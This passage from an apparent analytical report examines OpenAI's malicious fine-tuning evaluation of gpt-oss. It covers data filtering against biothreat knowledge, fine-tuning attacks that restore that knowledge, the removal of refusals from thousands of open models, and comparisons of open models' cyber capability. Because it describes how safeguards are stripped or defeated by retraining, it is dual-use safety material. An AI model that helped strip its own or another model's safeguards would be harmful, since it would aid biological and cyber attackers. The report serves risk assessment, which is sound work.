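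*Deep Ignorance* is the most direct evidence on how much filtering the training data reduces a model's knowledge of biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on the same general collection of text, but for some models they first removed documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which came to 8.4% of the main collection. The filtered models scored about the same as random guessing on one version of the WMDP biology questions, with no visible loss of skill in other subjects.

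The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them with roughly 24,000 scientific documents on the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best existing safeguards added after pre-training. Some of the knowledge remained hard to restore even with the right documents.

O'Brien and colleagues' attack was small, so its result offers only limited reassurance about gpt-oss. It took two GPUs about 17 hours, or 34 GPU-hours, which costs little more than $100 at a few dollars an hour. OpenAI's imagined attacker, with $1 million, could afford nearly 10,000 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that 300 million fragments is not very much in absolute terms and that a few thousand extra steps would add hardly anything to the cost. A model as large as gpt-oss-120b might also relearn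 the material from fewer documents than the much smaller models in their study needed.

Restoring the texts would add more to gpt-oss if OpenAI's filter removed most of the dangerous material, leaving real gaps that an attacker could try to fill, than if it let a lot through. The model did well on the Gryphon questions once it stopped refusing, which suggests that the filter let a lot through. But every other model that answered the questions also did well, so gpt-oss could still have gaps in rarer and more dangerous knowledge.

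Casper and colleagues counted gpt-oss among the cases where filtering had not worked. They read too much into the comparison with o4-mini, which concerned halving the biology data and did not isolate the effect of removing the most hazardous documents. *Deep Ignorance* removed a whole subject, so the two results don't conflict.

The browser probably made up for some of the knowledge that the filter removed. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well, although they had never learned the subject. OpenAI's fine-tuned model could also look up facts it did not know, so its scores already include part of the benefit of restoring the filtered knowledge.

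However, finding the right page is harder than reading it. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. Casper and colleagues thought the same might be true of language models, but they knew of no direct test in large ones. If so, a version of gpt-oss with the missing texts restored would also find more useful information with its browser. But O'Brien and colleagues noted that a person could often use the same search tool without a model, which limits how much a model adds when the information is easy to find.

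### Attackers who lack OpenAI's resources

All three shortfalls suggest that the model's true maximum is higher than OpenAI measured, but most attackers may well fall short of the measured level. OpenAI stressed in the model card that the fine-tuning had used its "field-leading training stack". Very few groups could match that, or recreate OpenAI's private training data, for a seven-figure sum.

People who modify open models to weaken their safeguards usually just remove the refusals, which is much simpler than the study's fine-tuning. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the number of open models deliberately stripped of safeguards at about 7,000. In 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported more than 8,000 on Hugging Face alone. The two counts come from different searches, so they don't measure growth.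 Researchers have also found variants trained specifically for malicious tasks, but these are less common.

OpenAI's version with anti-refusal training and a browser is a fair stand-in for an uncensored copy with web access. It scored within a few points of the fully tuned model in biology, and the cybersecurity training added little. The criticism is therefore right about the attackers, but accounting for it would change the scores very little.

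OpenAI had also trained that version to browse well and had removed its refusals without harming its general ability. An amateur might do either job worse, so the real gap could be somewhat wider.

The two criticisms are compatible because they concern different attackers. The table shows how OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity estimates probably err for four kinds of attacker. These judgements are rough because nobody has measured most of these cases.

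| Attacker | What they could add to gpt-oss | OpenAI's estimate is probably |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who downloads an uncensored copy | A browser and ready-made software | Slightly too high |
| A skilled group with about $1 million | Reinforcement learning, public question sets, a better scaffold | Too high or too low, depending on its data and patience |
| A biotechnology company or government programme | Large amounts of laboratory data, further pre-training | Too low |
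| Any of these several years later | Better tools, data and teacher models | Lower relative to what they could achieve than it was in 2025 |

Whether it is worse to test an attacker who is too strong or one who is too weak depends on the question. An evaluator predicting the total harm from thousands of separate users needs to know what ordinary attackers can do, and testing only a very strong one would exaggerate the danger. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could get the model to High at all, so its use of better methods than most attackers have is a strength, and the places where its methods fell short are the more serious problem.

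### How the estimate ages

OpenAI tried only a few methods in the summer of 2025, so its best score on a given test was, apart from measurement error, at most the highest that anyone could have gotten out of gpt-oss with the methods available then. Published methods stay available and people keep inventing new ones, so that maximum can't fall over time. OpenAI's August 2025 estimate of the maximum is therefore a lower bound for later years, at least for attackers with comparable resources.

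M(t) could rise as researchers publish better scaffolds and training methods and as new data sets appear. Stronger models can also write practice tasks and worked solutions, as o3 did for OpenAI's protocol training. In 2025, an attacker who wanted help from the strongest models had to use a company's servers, where the company might refuse or notice. An attacker can now get help in private from much stronger open models.

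None of this guarantees that the model's maximum capability will rise quickly. Its size and its inability to process images limit how much better training can improve it. OpenAI also tried and failed to improve gpt-oss using a stronger model's hacking solutions, which suggests that attackers may struggle to do so too.

The most direct check would be for an outside group to retrain gpt-oss with newer methods and repeat OpenAI's tests. The group could use the public capture-the-flag challenges and ProtocolQA if it reproduced OpenAI's changes to them, but it could not repeat the Tacit Knowledge test, because OpenAI has kept the questions private. People have continued to train the model for other purposes. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* described two fine-tuned versions that OpenAI itself released later in 2025, under the same permissive licence, to classify text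 according to a safety policy. That training was for a quite different skill, so it provides little evidence of how capable the model could become in biology or hacking.

A developer can try to slow the rise in a model's maximum capability by making the model hard to retrain. Casper and colleagues reported that other researchers had defeated the best safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. They found no mention of such safeguards in OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss. *Deep Ignorance* reported that filtering the pre-training data resisted fine-tuning for longer, but a developer has to do this before training the model.

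The harm from an increase in the model's maximum capability also depends on what defenders do in the meantime. If software makers fix vulnerabilities faster, a model that gets better at finding them may do no more damage than before. Wallace and colleagues called for investment in society's resilience to biological and cyber threats, and expected that even small open models might eventually reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that open models help defenders find and fix weaknesses. An older model like gpt-oss can help too, although defenders who want the best available tool can choose newer ones.

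### Open models in 2026

Attackers can also use newer open models, and this reduces the practical importance of the gpt-oss verdict more than any improvement to gpt-oss itself does. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared leading open models with earlier closed models and put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

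AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. It also tested the models on a simulated company network, where the attack took 32 steps from first foothold to completion. AISI estimated that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and got a similar result.

| Test | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Approximate gap |
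|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short security tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short security tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity overall | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

V4-Pro did worse on the network attack, falling short of a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its time. AISI considered the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had few networks to test on.

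A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in test scores. On a CAISI test that required models to write working attacks on the software behind the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had ever seen, and AISI did not claim that open models would match them just as quickly.

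These figures probably underestimate what an attacker could do. AISI wrote that it had made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability. CAISI did not test any version with its refusals removed, but GLM-5.2 complied with all ten of CAISI's agentic tasks in writing attack software, so refusals can't have lowered its score on those. Neither institute trained the models further for harm, so the fair comparison is with gpt-oss as OpenAI released it, not with the fine-tuned version.

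If open models trailed by 6 to 10 months through 2025, some of them would have matched the cyber skills of o3, which OpenAI launched in April 2025, by around the end of 2025. OpenAI had shown that gpt-oss stayed slightly below o3 even after fine-tuning. By the summer of 2026, an attacker who wanted a better open model for hacking could download GLM-5.2 instead of fine-tuning gpt-oss. OpenAI's finding about gpt-oss may still be correct, but it is no longer a good guide to what attackers can do with open models.

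There is less evidence on biology. AISI warned readers not to draw conclusions about other fields from its cyber tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks, and that the model refused none of the tasks in SaferAI's tests. This account is second-hand, and it doesn't show how GLM-5.2 would do on the protocol tests that decided the gpt-oss case. If it is roughly right, the biology verdict now matters much less in practice too.

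gpt-oss keeps one advantage for an attacker, which is that it runs on a single GPU. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters. Even with the compression OpenAI used for gpt-oss, it would take up about 170 GB and need three GPUs with 80 GB each. That is a modest obstacle for a funded group, and renting access is cheap. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either of the closed Opus models.

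### Whether other developers have repeated the test

Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would test their own models with malicious fine-tuning before releasing them openly. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was still the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests. They checked the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language models released between January and October 2025, including models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Six of the ten mentioned curating training data for safety, but only OpenAI reported testing how dangerous its model could become if someone altered it. Casper and colleagues noted that developers may have run tests without reporting them.

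The closest documented case since then is GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported on 14 August 2026 that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the weights after a safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Most developers do less than delay a release over dangerous capabilities. But testing the finished model can't show how much more dangerous it would become after a few weeks of malicious fine-tuning, and no public account of the evaluation shows that anyone tried such fine-tuning.

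Developers have little commercial reason to attempt malicious fine-tuning. It costs money, may force a company to withhold a model it has already paid for, and gives critics a published list of shortcomings. A company that reports only refusal rates avoids all of this. Casper and colleagues warned that, without common tests, developers may also be tempted to add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation but fail as soon as someone retrains the model.
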